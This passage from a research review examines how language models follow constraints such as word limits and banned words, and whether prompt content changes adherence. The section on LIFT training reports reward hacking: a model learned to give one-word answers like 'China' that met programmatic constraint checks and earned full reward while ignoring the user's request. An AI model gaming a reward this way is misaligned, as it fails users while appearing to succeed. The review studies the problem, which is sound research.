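A program could have counted the words, but Baxi left this to the judges. They agreed closely with each other, which doesn't show that they counted correctly. When Xie and Lee asked eleven models how many words a ten-word sentence contained, fewer than 20% of the answers were right. Scoring form and content separately is a good idea, but this U shape is weak evidence about prompts without a topic.

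### Rewarding the constraint and ignoring the topic

Even when a prompt has a topic, the training reward may not depend on it. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) compared two training sets for reinforcement learning. One was IFTrain, an existing public set that adds constraints to ordinary user requests. When they trained on it, a program gave each response a reward of 1 if it satisfied every constraint and 1/256 if it didn't, regardless of what the user had asked for.

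Scoped-constraint LIFT (2026) is unrelated to LIFT (2024), though they share an acronym. Its prompts ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and attach constraints to individual sections. Some constraints concern the content, such as covering the origins of an ice hockey tournament, and another language model judges whether the section satisfies them.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set and tracked its answers to held-out prompts. With IFTrain, the median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 of the maximum reward. With scoped-constraint LIFT (2026), the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer that short earned that much reward.

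One IFTrain prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full reward, because almost any one-word answer satisfies a ban on repetition. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. The short answers that generators gave after LIFT-plus training look similar, although that training used preference pairs rather than a program's checks.

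Benchmarks that check only constraints would not reveal the problem. After 180 steps of training on IFTrain, the model's score rose from 27% to 43% on IFBench, which uses the same kind of checks, but fell from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF, where experts wrote the grading criteria. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the model was at least not getting better at what users asked for, and its typical answer had lost three quarters of its length.

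The difference in answer length between the two sets could have more than one cause. Scoped-constraint LIFT (2026) asks for documents, which call for long answers, so the model trained on it would have written more in any case. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which the constraints apply to the whole answer as they do in IFTrain. Answers didn't collapse there either, so the content part of the reward is the most likely explanation. But the topics still came from Wikipedia in one set and from real chats in the other. Training on the IFTrain prompts with a content check added to the reward would show whether the reward is the cause.

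The content check may not need to be very accurate. The judge model accepted 45 of the 78 sections that people had marked as failing. Even so, the answers in these runs stayed long, perhaps because a one-word answer is easy to reject.

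## Is following one kind of constraint the same ability as following another?

Following one kind of constraint is only partly the same ability as following another. Training on a mixture of constraints helps models follow some that they weren't trained on, but getting better at following length constraints does little for the others. Cai, Zhu and colleagues used prompts with no topic to train reward models to prefer responses of the right length. Whether that result extends to bullet points or required words depends on how much those constraints have in common with length.

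Suppose three people ask a model to explain photosynthesis, one in 80 words or less, one without commas and one using the word "river". In each case, the model has to recognise a constraint on form and give it enough weight to change what it would otherwise write. That could be a shared ability. Carrying out the constraint clearly differs, since the model has to keep count in the first case, avoid a character throughout in the second and find one suitable place for a word in the third.

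### A signal that predicts success

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for something shared across types of constraint in the activations of four models, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They paired five types of constraint with the same 100 writing tasks. Three types concerned keywords, one required placeholders and one required a particular closing sentence. None concerned length. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the answer would comply.

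The scores below give the probability that the linear probe ranks a random compliant answer above a random non-compliant one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | New tasks, familiar constraint types | New constraint type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The signal carried over to new topics but not to new types of constraint, even when the data was extended to 25 types with 20 tasks each. Even the keyword constraints had little in common. Linear probes trained on the other four types did no better than chance at predicting whether a model would avoid a forbidden word.

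The first column is encouraging for tests with empty prompts because it suggests that the signal for a constraint doesn't depend on a particular topic. But a linear probe could also score well there by identifying the constraint type and learning how often the model follows it. Phi-3-mini, for example, always used keywords the required number of times. This shortcut would work on new tasks and fail on new constraint types, which matches the pattern in the table.

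The signal has some effect on the answers. When Heo and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction the linear probe associated with success, compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random shifts lowered it. They also found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or constraint was.

### Applying a constraint that the prompt doesn't mention

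A second approach isolates each constraint by subtraction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, gave a model the same request with and without a constraint and compared its activations at the last token of the prompt. Over N such pairs, the average difference is

v = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ),

where xᵢ⁺ is the activation with the constraint and xᵢ the activation without it. Averaging over many requests should cancel most of what belongs to any one topic. They then rescaled this difference and added it to the model's activations while it answered a new request that didn't mention the constraint. This is roughly the reverse of an empty prompt, since the content stays and the words of the constraint disappear.

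When the prompt didn't state the format constraint, four small models met it by accident about 10% of the time, and this steering raised that to about 30%. When the prompt did state the constraint, steering clearly helped only two of the four.

A constraint can be at least partly separated from the topic, but Stolfo and colleagues needed a different vector for each format constraint. The vector for JSON, a data format, made curly brackets more likely, and the one for lowercase made the word "lower" more likely. These vectors look more like descriptions of the desired output than a general push to comply. Vectors for banning a word made that word more likely, so they had to subtract a vector for including it instead.

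For length, they used general instructions such as "The answer should be brief". Adding the resulting vector at greater strength gave shorter answers, and in one example a film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. The same vector also helped a model keep to stated limits ranging from one to five sentences. It can't have contained those limits, so it must have worked by making answers shorter in general. This resembles the shortcut that reward models may have learned from "less" and "more".

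Steering has not become reliable since those early results. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several ways of steering three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards five constraints. Stating the constraint in the prompt worked 90% to 96% of the time. The best steering method for each model worked 28% to 39% of the time, compared with at most 3% for no steering.

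Steering worked better for lowercase text than for most other constraints, but it never made a model end its answer with "Hope this helps!" Stolfo and colleagues also had trouble with endings, and suspected that averaging over many different closing sentences had blurred the vector. That can't explain the failure in *RealControlBench*, where the closing sentence was always the same. Timing seems a likelier cause. Lowercase applies to every word, so a constant push is enough, but a closing sentence belongs only after the answer is finished.

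### Nine tasks compared

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) make the most direct case against a single instruction-following ability. They used nine tasks, several nearly free of content, such as "Generate a sentence with 4 words". The others covered character counts, including or excluding a word, JSON, formality, sentiment, toxicity and topic, although a required topic is content rather than a constraint.

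For each of nine tasks, researchers trained specialist classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a response satisfied its prompt. They also trained general classifiers on all the tasks together. Averaged over the tasks, the specialists were right 76% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 75% for Gemma 2 2B and 71% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The general classifiers were right 72%, 68% and 63% of the time for the same models. These averages include layers and positions where no classifier does well, so the gap between specialist and general classifiers matters more than their absolute accuracy.

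The tasks could still share a good deal despite a gap of 4 to 8 points. But the general classifiers' scores don't show that they share anything, because one classifier can combine several unrelated signals. Applying a specialist to a task it wasn't trained on is more informative. Most specialists transferred poorly, with some exceptions. For example, the Llama specialist for topic was right 78% to 87% of the time on sentiment and word exclusion.

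Rocchetti and Ferrara then deleted one task's information from the activations to see whether another task's specialist still worked. They trained a linear classifier for the first task, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers for that task were barely better than chance. They measured the damage to the second task as

normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

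If removing the information about JSON lowered a word-count specialist's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the drop would be 0.2/0.4, or half of the specialist's advantage over guessing. The actual drops were large for only a few pairs of tasks, and often in only one direction. Removing what the general classifier had used did little harm to most specialists, which is evidence against a common signal that every task depends on.

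They also checked whether the signals appear without a constraint, by having the models continue openings such as "What a beautiful". Most signals in Llama were close to zero. Several in Qwen were stronger than with a constraint, so the classifiers had probably picked up general features of text. The baseline also left out the chat template, which could explain some of the difference in Llama.

### What the classifiers could have detected

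Accuracy stayed near chance until the response began, then rose to between 85% and 95%. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints as they write rather than plan for them beforehand. But Heo and colleagues found that their linear probes predicted success before the first word.

The difference may come entirely from the choice of responses. Heo and colleagues used each model's own answers. Rocchetti and Ferrara used a fixed pool of text from four models and several existing collections, and made wrong examples by swapping responses between prompts. For example, a good 20-word sentence became a wrong answer to a request for 5 words. Before the response starts, the activations depend only on the prompt, and similar prompts could precede right or wrong responses. Classifiers would then do no better than chance, whether or not models plan.

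The fixed pool also limits the experiment to how a model processes a given response, so it doesn't test how the model writes one. A model may detect that a sentence has four words and still be poor at producing four-word sentences.

Linear probes also have more general limits. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that fails on a new constraint may have missed a shared process that leaves a different trace for each constraint. Deleting information is a stronger test, but Rocchetti and Ferrara measured how this affected other classifiers, not the models' writing. Their results are decent evidence that no single linear signal marks success on all nine tasks, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about how those models produce a compliant answer.

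### Which constraints models follow

If following constraints were one ability, a model good at one constraint should usually be good at the others. Purpura, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), running seven models in November 2025 on 4,000 prompts with 1 to 20 constraints each. The table gives compliance in percent for four of the 21 constraints and five of the models.

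| Constraint | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3 8B | Mixtral-8x7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond in JSON | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Organise the body into dashed lists | 96.9 | 33.6 | 74.7 | 7.0 | 66.3 |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 87.2 | 62.1 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| Keep the body to 2–3 paragraphs | 76.1 | 99.3 | 57.2 | 94.5 | 84.8 |

The small DeepSeek model almost always produced JSON but almost never produced the lists, though both are format constraints. Qwen3 did better than Mixtral on one length constraint and worse on another. Conflicts between constraints may explain some of this, because the same prompt could ask for lists and for two or three paragraphs, and fitting a text into fewer paragraphs makes each one longer.

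Purpura and colleagues also measured which constraints models tend to meet or fail together. Requiring certain keywords made it harder to keep a text readable, with correlations of about −0.3 in Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral. The highest positive correlation they highlight, 0.87 in DeepSeek, is between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. But DeepSeek failed each of these in only about 0.1% of roughly 2,000 prompts, so that correlation depends on only a few answers.

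Vasileva found that in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, failing one constraint had little connection to failing another. The average correlation across 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067. The few strong correlations involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also tends to fail an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences have to spell a word.

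Following different constraints could draw on a shared ability even if failures are nearly independent. A student who gets 80% of exam questions right may make scattered mistakes, so one wrong answer is little help in predicting the next. Differences between models suggest a general factor. With eight constraints in the prompt, the models met 41% of them on average and met all eight in 5.7% of prompts. If each constraint had the same independent 41% chance, they would have met all eight in only 0.08% of prompts. Part of the gap arises because the average mixes strong and weak models, and a model with an 80% chance on each constraint would meet all eight about 17% of the time. The general factor could simply be overall capability, though.

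Adding more constraints also affects some constraints more than others. Vasileva compared each constraint's pass rate with a score that gives credit for near misses. The difference was about 49 points for avoiding a letter but only 2 for including a required word. Pass rates tended to fall most for constraints with a large difference, presumably because one slip anywhere in the text breaks them. Avoiding a letter was an exception, and its pass rate fell little.

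The evidence is mixed on whether a constraint's position in the list affects how reliably models follow it. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in prompts with up to 12 of them and found that position had almost no effect.

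### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Training gives the best evidence for a shared component. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench because models had become very good at IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 types of constraint that a program can check. IFBench uses 58 new types, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the old constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so part of the gap between scores on the two benchmarks must be due to difficulty.

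Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models with a reward for meeting constraints, using the IFEval types and 29 others but none from IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B also improved on IFBench, from 31.3% to 45.9%. So practice on some constraints helps with others. However, they designed the 29 extra types to teach basic skills like counting and copying, which many of the IFBench constraints also require.

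Part of the transfer may come from the models giving constraints higher priority rather than becoming more skilled at following them. When GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers against the request alone, it rated them lower after training than before. This higher priority could apply to every type of constraint, but a prompt without content can't test it because the constraint has nothing to compete with.

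Models seem to need separate practice with length constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of constraint out of training at a time, IFEval scores fell most when the missing category was length or keywords, and hardly changed when it was letter case or format. The model already met 94% of the format constraints before this training but only 69% of the length constraints, so it had less room to improve on format. Training also transferred imperfectly between different ranges of the same constraint. For example, training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences prepared a model less well for limits of 1 to 20 than training on limits of 1 to 20 did.

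*VerIF* (2025) describes similar training on five kinds of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Performance improved on most IFEval categories, including some outside the training data, but it improved more on the kinds in the training data. It did not clearly improve for constraints on how an answer starts or ends, which is consistent with steering working poorly on endings.

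### What following a length limit takes

To write 80 words, a model has to keep track of how much it has written, plan how much to say and stop at the right point. In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues separated the first of these from the rest, and practice at counting words helped only when they followed it with training that directly rewarded the right length:

reward = max(0, 1 − |actual length − target| / target).

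A 140-word answer to a request for 80 words would earn 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. Models that had first practised counting scored 3.9 points higher after this training than models that had not. The full LARFT method, which combines counting practice with this training, added another 3.0 points. Learning to perceive length therefore helps a model control it, but isn't enough on its own.

The activations of Qwen2.5-7B fit this division. A linear probe could estimate an answer's length at the end of the answer from as early as the second of 28 layers, but at the first token it could predict the final length only from about the tenth layer on. Zhang and colleagues interpret the signal at the first token as planning. But the prompts in this test contained a target length, so the probe may partly have detected the requested length rather than a plan. That would also help explain why prediction worked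 best in the model trained with LARFT, whose answers came closest to the target.

The same experiments test fairly directly whether skill at following length constraints carries over to other constraints. The table gives LIFEBench length scores and IFEval scores before and after LARFT training. Length is only one of IFEval's nine categories.

| Model | Length, before | Length, after | IFEval, before | IFEval, after |
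|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.4 |

The length score rose by 27 points on average, while the IFEval score fell by about 2. Narrow training can damage a model generally, which might hide a small benefit to IFEval. With the length reward alone, for example, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12 points on IFEval but also 8 on school maths problems. Still, if following length and other constraints depended mainly on one ability, a 27-point gain in the length score should have raised the IFEval scores noticeably.

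## Does the content of a prompt change how well a constraint is followed?

The content of a prompt can greatly change how well a model follows a constraint. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found that a model used a banned word in 5% of its answers when the question made that word unlikely, and in 44% when the question strongly called for it. The instructions differed only in the banned word.

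### What removing the content assumes

Let A(c, x) be the probability that a model's response satisfies constraint c when the prompt's content is x. A test with an empty prompt measures A(c, empty). That score is a good measure of how well the model follows c in general only if A(c, x) is close to A(c, empty) for most of the content people send.

Suppose a model had these rates of adherence, which are invented:

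| Content | "80 words or less" | "80 words or more" |
|---|---|---|
| "empty prompt" | 98% | 60% |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 99% | 50% |
| Explain photosynthesis | 65% | 99% |

With the empty prompt, the model seems excellent at following maximum lengths and mediocre at following minimum ones. With the photosynthesis question, which naturally calls for a long answer, it's the other way round. Adding the question lowers the maximum-length score by 33 points and raises the minimum-length score by 39, so no single correction to the empty-prompt scores would work for both. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (here, the prompt) depends on another (the type of limit).

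Tests with empty prompts can rank models correctly even if content changes how well the models follow a constraint. If content lowered every model's adherence by ten points, for example, the tests would overstate each model's rate but keep the order the same. The ranking becomes unreliable if content affects some models much more than others.

### The same objection in brain imaging

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had this problem for decades. To find where the brain carries out some mental process, they often compare a task that includes the process with a similar one that doesn't, and attribute the difference to the process. This method, called cognitive subtraction, relies on the assumption, known as pure insertion, that adding a process doesn't change the others.

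*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston et al., 1996) rejected that assumption, using object naming as its example. To name an object, a person has to recognise it and then retrieve the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds when people recognise objects, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. Researchers who tested name retrieval alone would have concluded that the region played no part in it.

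Emptying a prompt is also a form of subtraction, since it removes the content and assumes that the model handles the constraint as before. As a remedy, Friston and colleagues proposed a factorial design, which tests the processes in combination so that researchers can measure the interaction instead of assuming there is none. Whether constraints and content interact in language models is a separate empirical question, and the evidence is uneven.

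### Banning the word that the question calls for

Rana's experiment is the most direct test. It used 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as "A hammer is used to drive in ___". Rana first measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give the expected word, then banned that word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The fitted curve is

P(answer uses the banned word) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · p),

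where p is the word's probability without the ban and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry loss. The formula gives about 5% when p is 0, 17% when p is 0.5 and 45% when p is 1.

A constraint-only prompt would probably give the banned word a low probability even without the ban. If the whole prompt is "Do not use the word 'nails'", the model has little reason to write about nails, so it should comply about 95% of the time, even though the ban does almost nothing. In Rana's averages, a ban left the word's probability practically unchanged when it started below 20%. The ban had the most effect when the word started at 80% or higher, lowering its probability by about 56 percentage points, but adherence was also worst in those cases.

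An empty prompt might also make a ban harder to follow. Naming a word can prime the model to use it, and with no question in the prompt, the banned word would be the only concrete thing mentioned. Among the 1,004 prompts with the least likely words, the model's most probable answer broke the ban in 62. In those 62, the ban had raised the word's probability by 41 points on average.

The 44% is probably too high for everyday requests. These prompts required a one-word answer, so the ban often ruled out the only correct one. Someone writing a paragraph can usually avoid a banned word. The experiment also tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. The curve describes averages well but individual prompts poorly, so a word's initial probability is only part of what makes a ban hard to follow.

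### The same limits on different tasks

*LIFEBench* is the closest thing to a factorial test for length. Zhang and colleagues combined 360 requests with ten lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Every request came with every limit, so differences between tasks can't be due to some tasks having easier limits. Of the 26 models, 19 had their lowest length scores on summarising, and 14 had their highest on creative writing.

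The texts to be summarised ran to 10,000 words or more, so the amount of input might matter more than the task. To test this, Zhang and colleagues cut some of these texts to three lengths and had the models continue them. As the input grew, length scores fell markedly in 21 models, by up to 13.6 points. This is decent evidence that content affects adherence even when the task stays the same. But none of the requests was empty, so the results don't show which kind of content an empty prompt would resemble.

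A prompt's content can also lead a model toward a style that conflicts with the constraint. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, includes a request to describe a change in someone's face neutrally, without interpreting the emotion, but some models wrote "he appears to be happy". Other models, asked to write cooking instructions with a rhetorical device such as a simile, wrote clear instructions but left the device out. These are individual examples without failure rates, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur.

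### Adding a persona

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, changed a different part of the prompt, the role assigned to the model. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, made a version of each without it, and added the same constraints, between one and three, to both versions. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist".

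With the persona, all eight models satisfied every constraint less often, by 17 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 78% to 58% and Gemini 3 Flash from 89% to 60%. The answers also tended to be longer, which gives a model more chances to break a rule, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result.

Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the response, such as word counts and required or forbidden words, and less for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues think that the expert detail a persona encourages conflicts with constraints on the text itself. If so, an empty prompt would remove that conflict for some constraints and make little difference to others.

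Scores fell surprisingly far for a change as small as adding a persona. All eight models scored between 75% and 89% without a persona and between 52% and 60% with one. The narrow range with a persona might mean that some of the persona prompts had a flaw that affected every model, such as constraints that didn't fit the rewritten request. A persona is also not quite content, since it changes how the model approaches a topic without naming a new one.

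### Reasoning before the answer

An intervention can also help with some constraints and hurt with others while the prompt stays the same. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on the 541 prompts of IFEval with built-in reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

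Averaged over constraint types, reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for constraints that require an overall plan, such as counting or coordinating parts of the answer. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for constraints that depend on exact local form, where one stray character is a failure. Much of that loss came from changes in the length of the final answer. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

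Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the opposite signs in Qwen3 are partly a result of the sorting. Four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family provide better evidence, because Senthil Kumar applied the same groups to them unchanged. In all four, reasoning raised scores on the planning group by 11 to 20 points and lowered scores on the exact-form group by 5 to 10 points.

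A reasoning model normally has to think about the question as well as the constraint. With an empty prompt, it could spend all of its reasoning on counting words or checking its layout. Its score might then be better than on a real request, and the gap might be larger for some constraints than for others.

### Small changes to a prompt

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how consistently models follow instructions when a prompt changes slightly. It uses nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a constraint that the scoring ignores, and three alter the original constraint or the task, for example by changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on this measure, compared with 95.9% on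 the original prompts alone.

The drop looks worse than it is. If GPT-5 had failed one of the ten prompts in each group it lost, it would have passed 97.8% of all the prompts, which is higher than its score on the originals. The drop would show that the changes caused failures only if it were larger than the drop from running the original prompt ten times with random sampling.

GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. The figure was 88.7% for the original and three altered versions, and 86.5% for the original and three versions with an added constraint. GPT-5 therefore did only slightly worse when the prompt's requirements changed than when its wording did. The altered versions mostly changed a number or a similar setting, and they changed the task only when the constraint had no such setting, as with JSON. So these results are evidence that wording matters,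 but they have little to do with topics.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Even a small step, such as from "at most 600" to "at most 610", could make many of Qwen3-8B's answers fail, although the looser limit should be easier to meet. If a ten-word change to the limit can do this, a score based on a single phrase like "empty prompt" is unreliable, and a test would need several wordings of both the limit and the placeholder.

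### When the constraint holds and the answer suffers

Constraints can also interfere with the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They kept only the problems that a model had already solved, derived five constraints from features of its correct answer, such as its length or the words it used, and gave the model each problem again with those constraints attached. The constraints should not have made the problem harder, because the model could have satisfied them all by repeating its answer.

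All 21 models solved fewer of the problems the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, still solving 97% of its maths problems, 93% of its programming problems and 85% of its questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini still solved 94% of its maths problems but only 51% of its programming problems.

Some of this loss has causes other than the constraints. As a control, Qi and colleagues rewrote the maths problems to the same length as the constrained versions, but without constraints. They call the drop negligible, but the six models tested lost 5% of their solved problems on average, compared with 11% when the constraints were added. About half of the loss in maths may therefore come simply from changing the prompt. Some failures were also format errors, such as a missing unit, rather than mistakes in the solution.

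The harm depended on the combination of constraint and task. This table gives the percentage of solved problems that the smaller models, with up to 72 billion parameters, still solved after Qi and colleagues added a single constraint:

| Constraint | Maths | Combining facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 87.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Keyword | 89.0 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Style | 89.6 | 74.2 | 83.0 |
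| Method | 90.4 | 74.9 | 86.9 |
| Structure | 90.3 | 77.4 | 87.4 |

The choice of constraint made a difference of only 3 points in maths but 17 in programming, presumably because requiring or forbidding a word can break a program. A researcher who tested keyword constraints only on maths problems would have badly underestimated the harm they do to code.

These figures measure task success rather than adherence, which can stay high while the answers get worse. When Qi and colleagues required between 1 and 16 keywords in maths answers, eight models met more than 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. A test with an empty prompt can't detect this failure because it contains no problem to solve.

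### In defence of an unnatural test

A controlled test can be useful without resembling ordinary use. Reading isolated letters on an optician's chart is nothing like reading a road sign from a moving car, but someone who can't make out the letters will probably struggle with the sign. Similarly, a model that can't write exactly 80 words on a subject of its own choosing probably can't do it on photosynthesis either. Failure on an exact count is therefore more informative than success. The argument is weaker for minimum lengths, because a real question gives the model something to write about.

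The reward-model experiments also support testing with empty prompts. Cai and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that set a length limit but no topic, and the models' preference for compliant responses carried over to ordinary questions. If following a limit depended heavily on the content, this transfer should have been much worse.

But their test couldn't reveal a conflict between the limit and the content, because the two responses in each pair were versions of the same answer. Suppose a reward model gives both versions of a photosynthesis explanation 3 points for content and subtracts 1 point for breaking the limit. The compliant version wins by 3 to 2, but it would also win if the penalty were a tenth of a point. A high length accuracy therefore shows that the penalty exists, but not that it is large enough to outweigh a difference in content.

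Now suppose the compliant response is a muddled explanation worth 1 point and the one that breaks the limit is still worth 3. With the same penalty of 1, the response that breaks the limit scores higher, 2 to 1, so the model no longer enforces the limit. Whether it should is debatable, since many users would rather have a good explanation that runs five words over than a muddled one that fits.

### A crossed experiment

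Measuring the interaction would take a crossed experiment, in which every constraint appears with every kind of content. The content would be either empty, neutral (a request that the model would usually answer within the constraint anyway) or demanding (a request whose natural answer breaks it). The same request can be neutral for one constraint and demanding for another:

| Constraint | Neutral content | Demanding content |
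|---|---|---|
| 80 words or less | What is the capital of Australia? | Explain photosynthesis |
| 80 words or more | Explain photosynthesis | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Do not use the word "leaf" | What is the capital of Australia? | Explain photosynthesis |

To find out which requests are demanding, researchers could run each one without the constraint and count how often the answer complies by chance, much as Rana measured each word's probability before banning it.

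For two constraints c₁ and c₂ and some demanding content x, the interaction is

[A(c₁, x) − A(c₁, empty)] − [A(c₂, x) − A(c₂, empty)].

If the interaction between constraint and content is close to zero for most pairs of constraints, content makes all of them harder by about the same amount, and an empty prompt shows which ones are difficult for a model. With about 80% adherence and 400 independent responses for each of the four rates, the standard error of the interaction would be 4 points, so the experiment could detect an interaction of 10 points fairly reliably. The responses should cover many different topics, because 400 answers about photosynthesis would mostly show how well the model follows constraints on that topic.

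Changes in percentage points can be misleading when a constraint is almost always followed. A fall from 98% to 88% multiplies the number of failures by six, while the same 10-point fall from 60% to 50% increases it by only a quarter. Reporting the change in odds as well would show whether an apparent interaction arises only because one constraint started close to 100%.

The experiment should also score answer quality separately from whether the constraint was followed, since Qi and colleagues' results suggest that a model may follow a constraint by doing the task badly. It should put replies that ask what the user wants in their own category.

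An equivalent test for reward models could start with two equally good responses, one that meets the limit and one that breaks it, as in the length test by Cai and colleagues. Researchers would then make the compliant response gradually worse until the model stops preferring it. Comparing that point for models trained with and without topics would show whether a limit learned from empty prompts affects a model's preferences as much as one learned from real questions.
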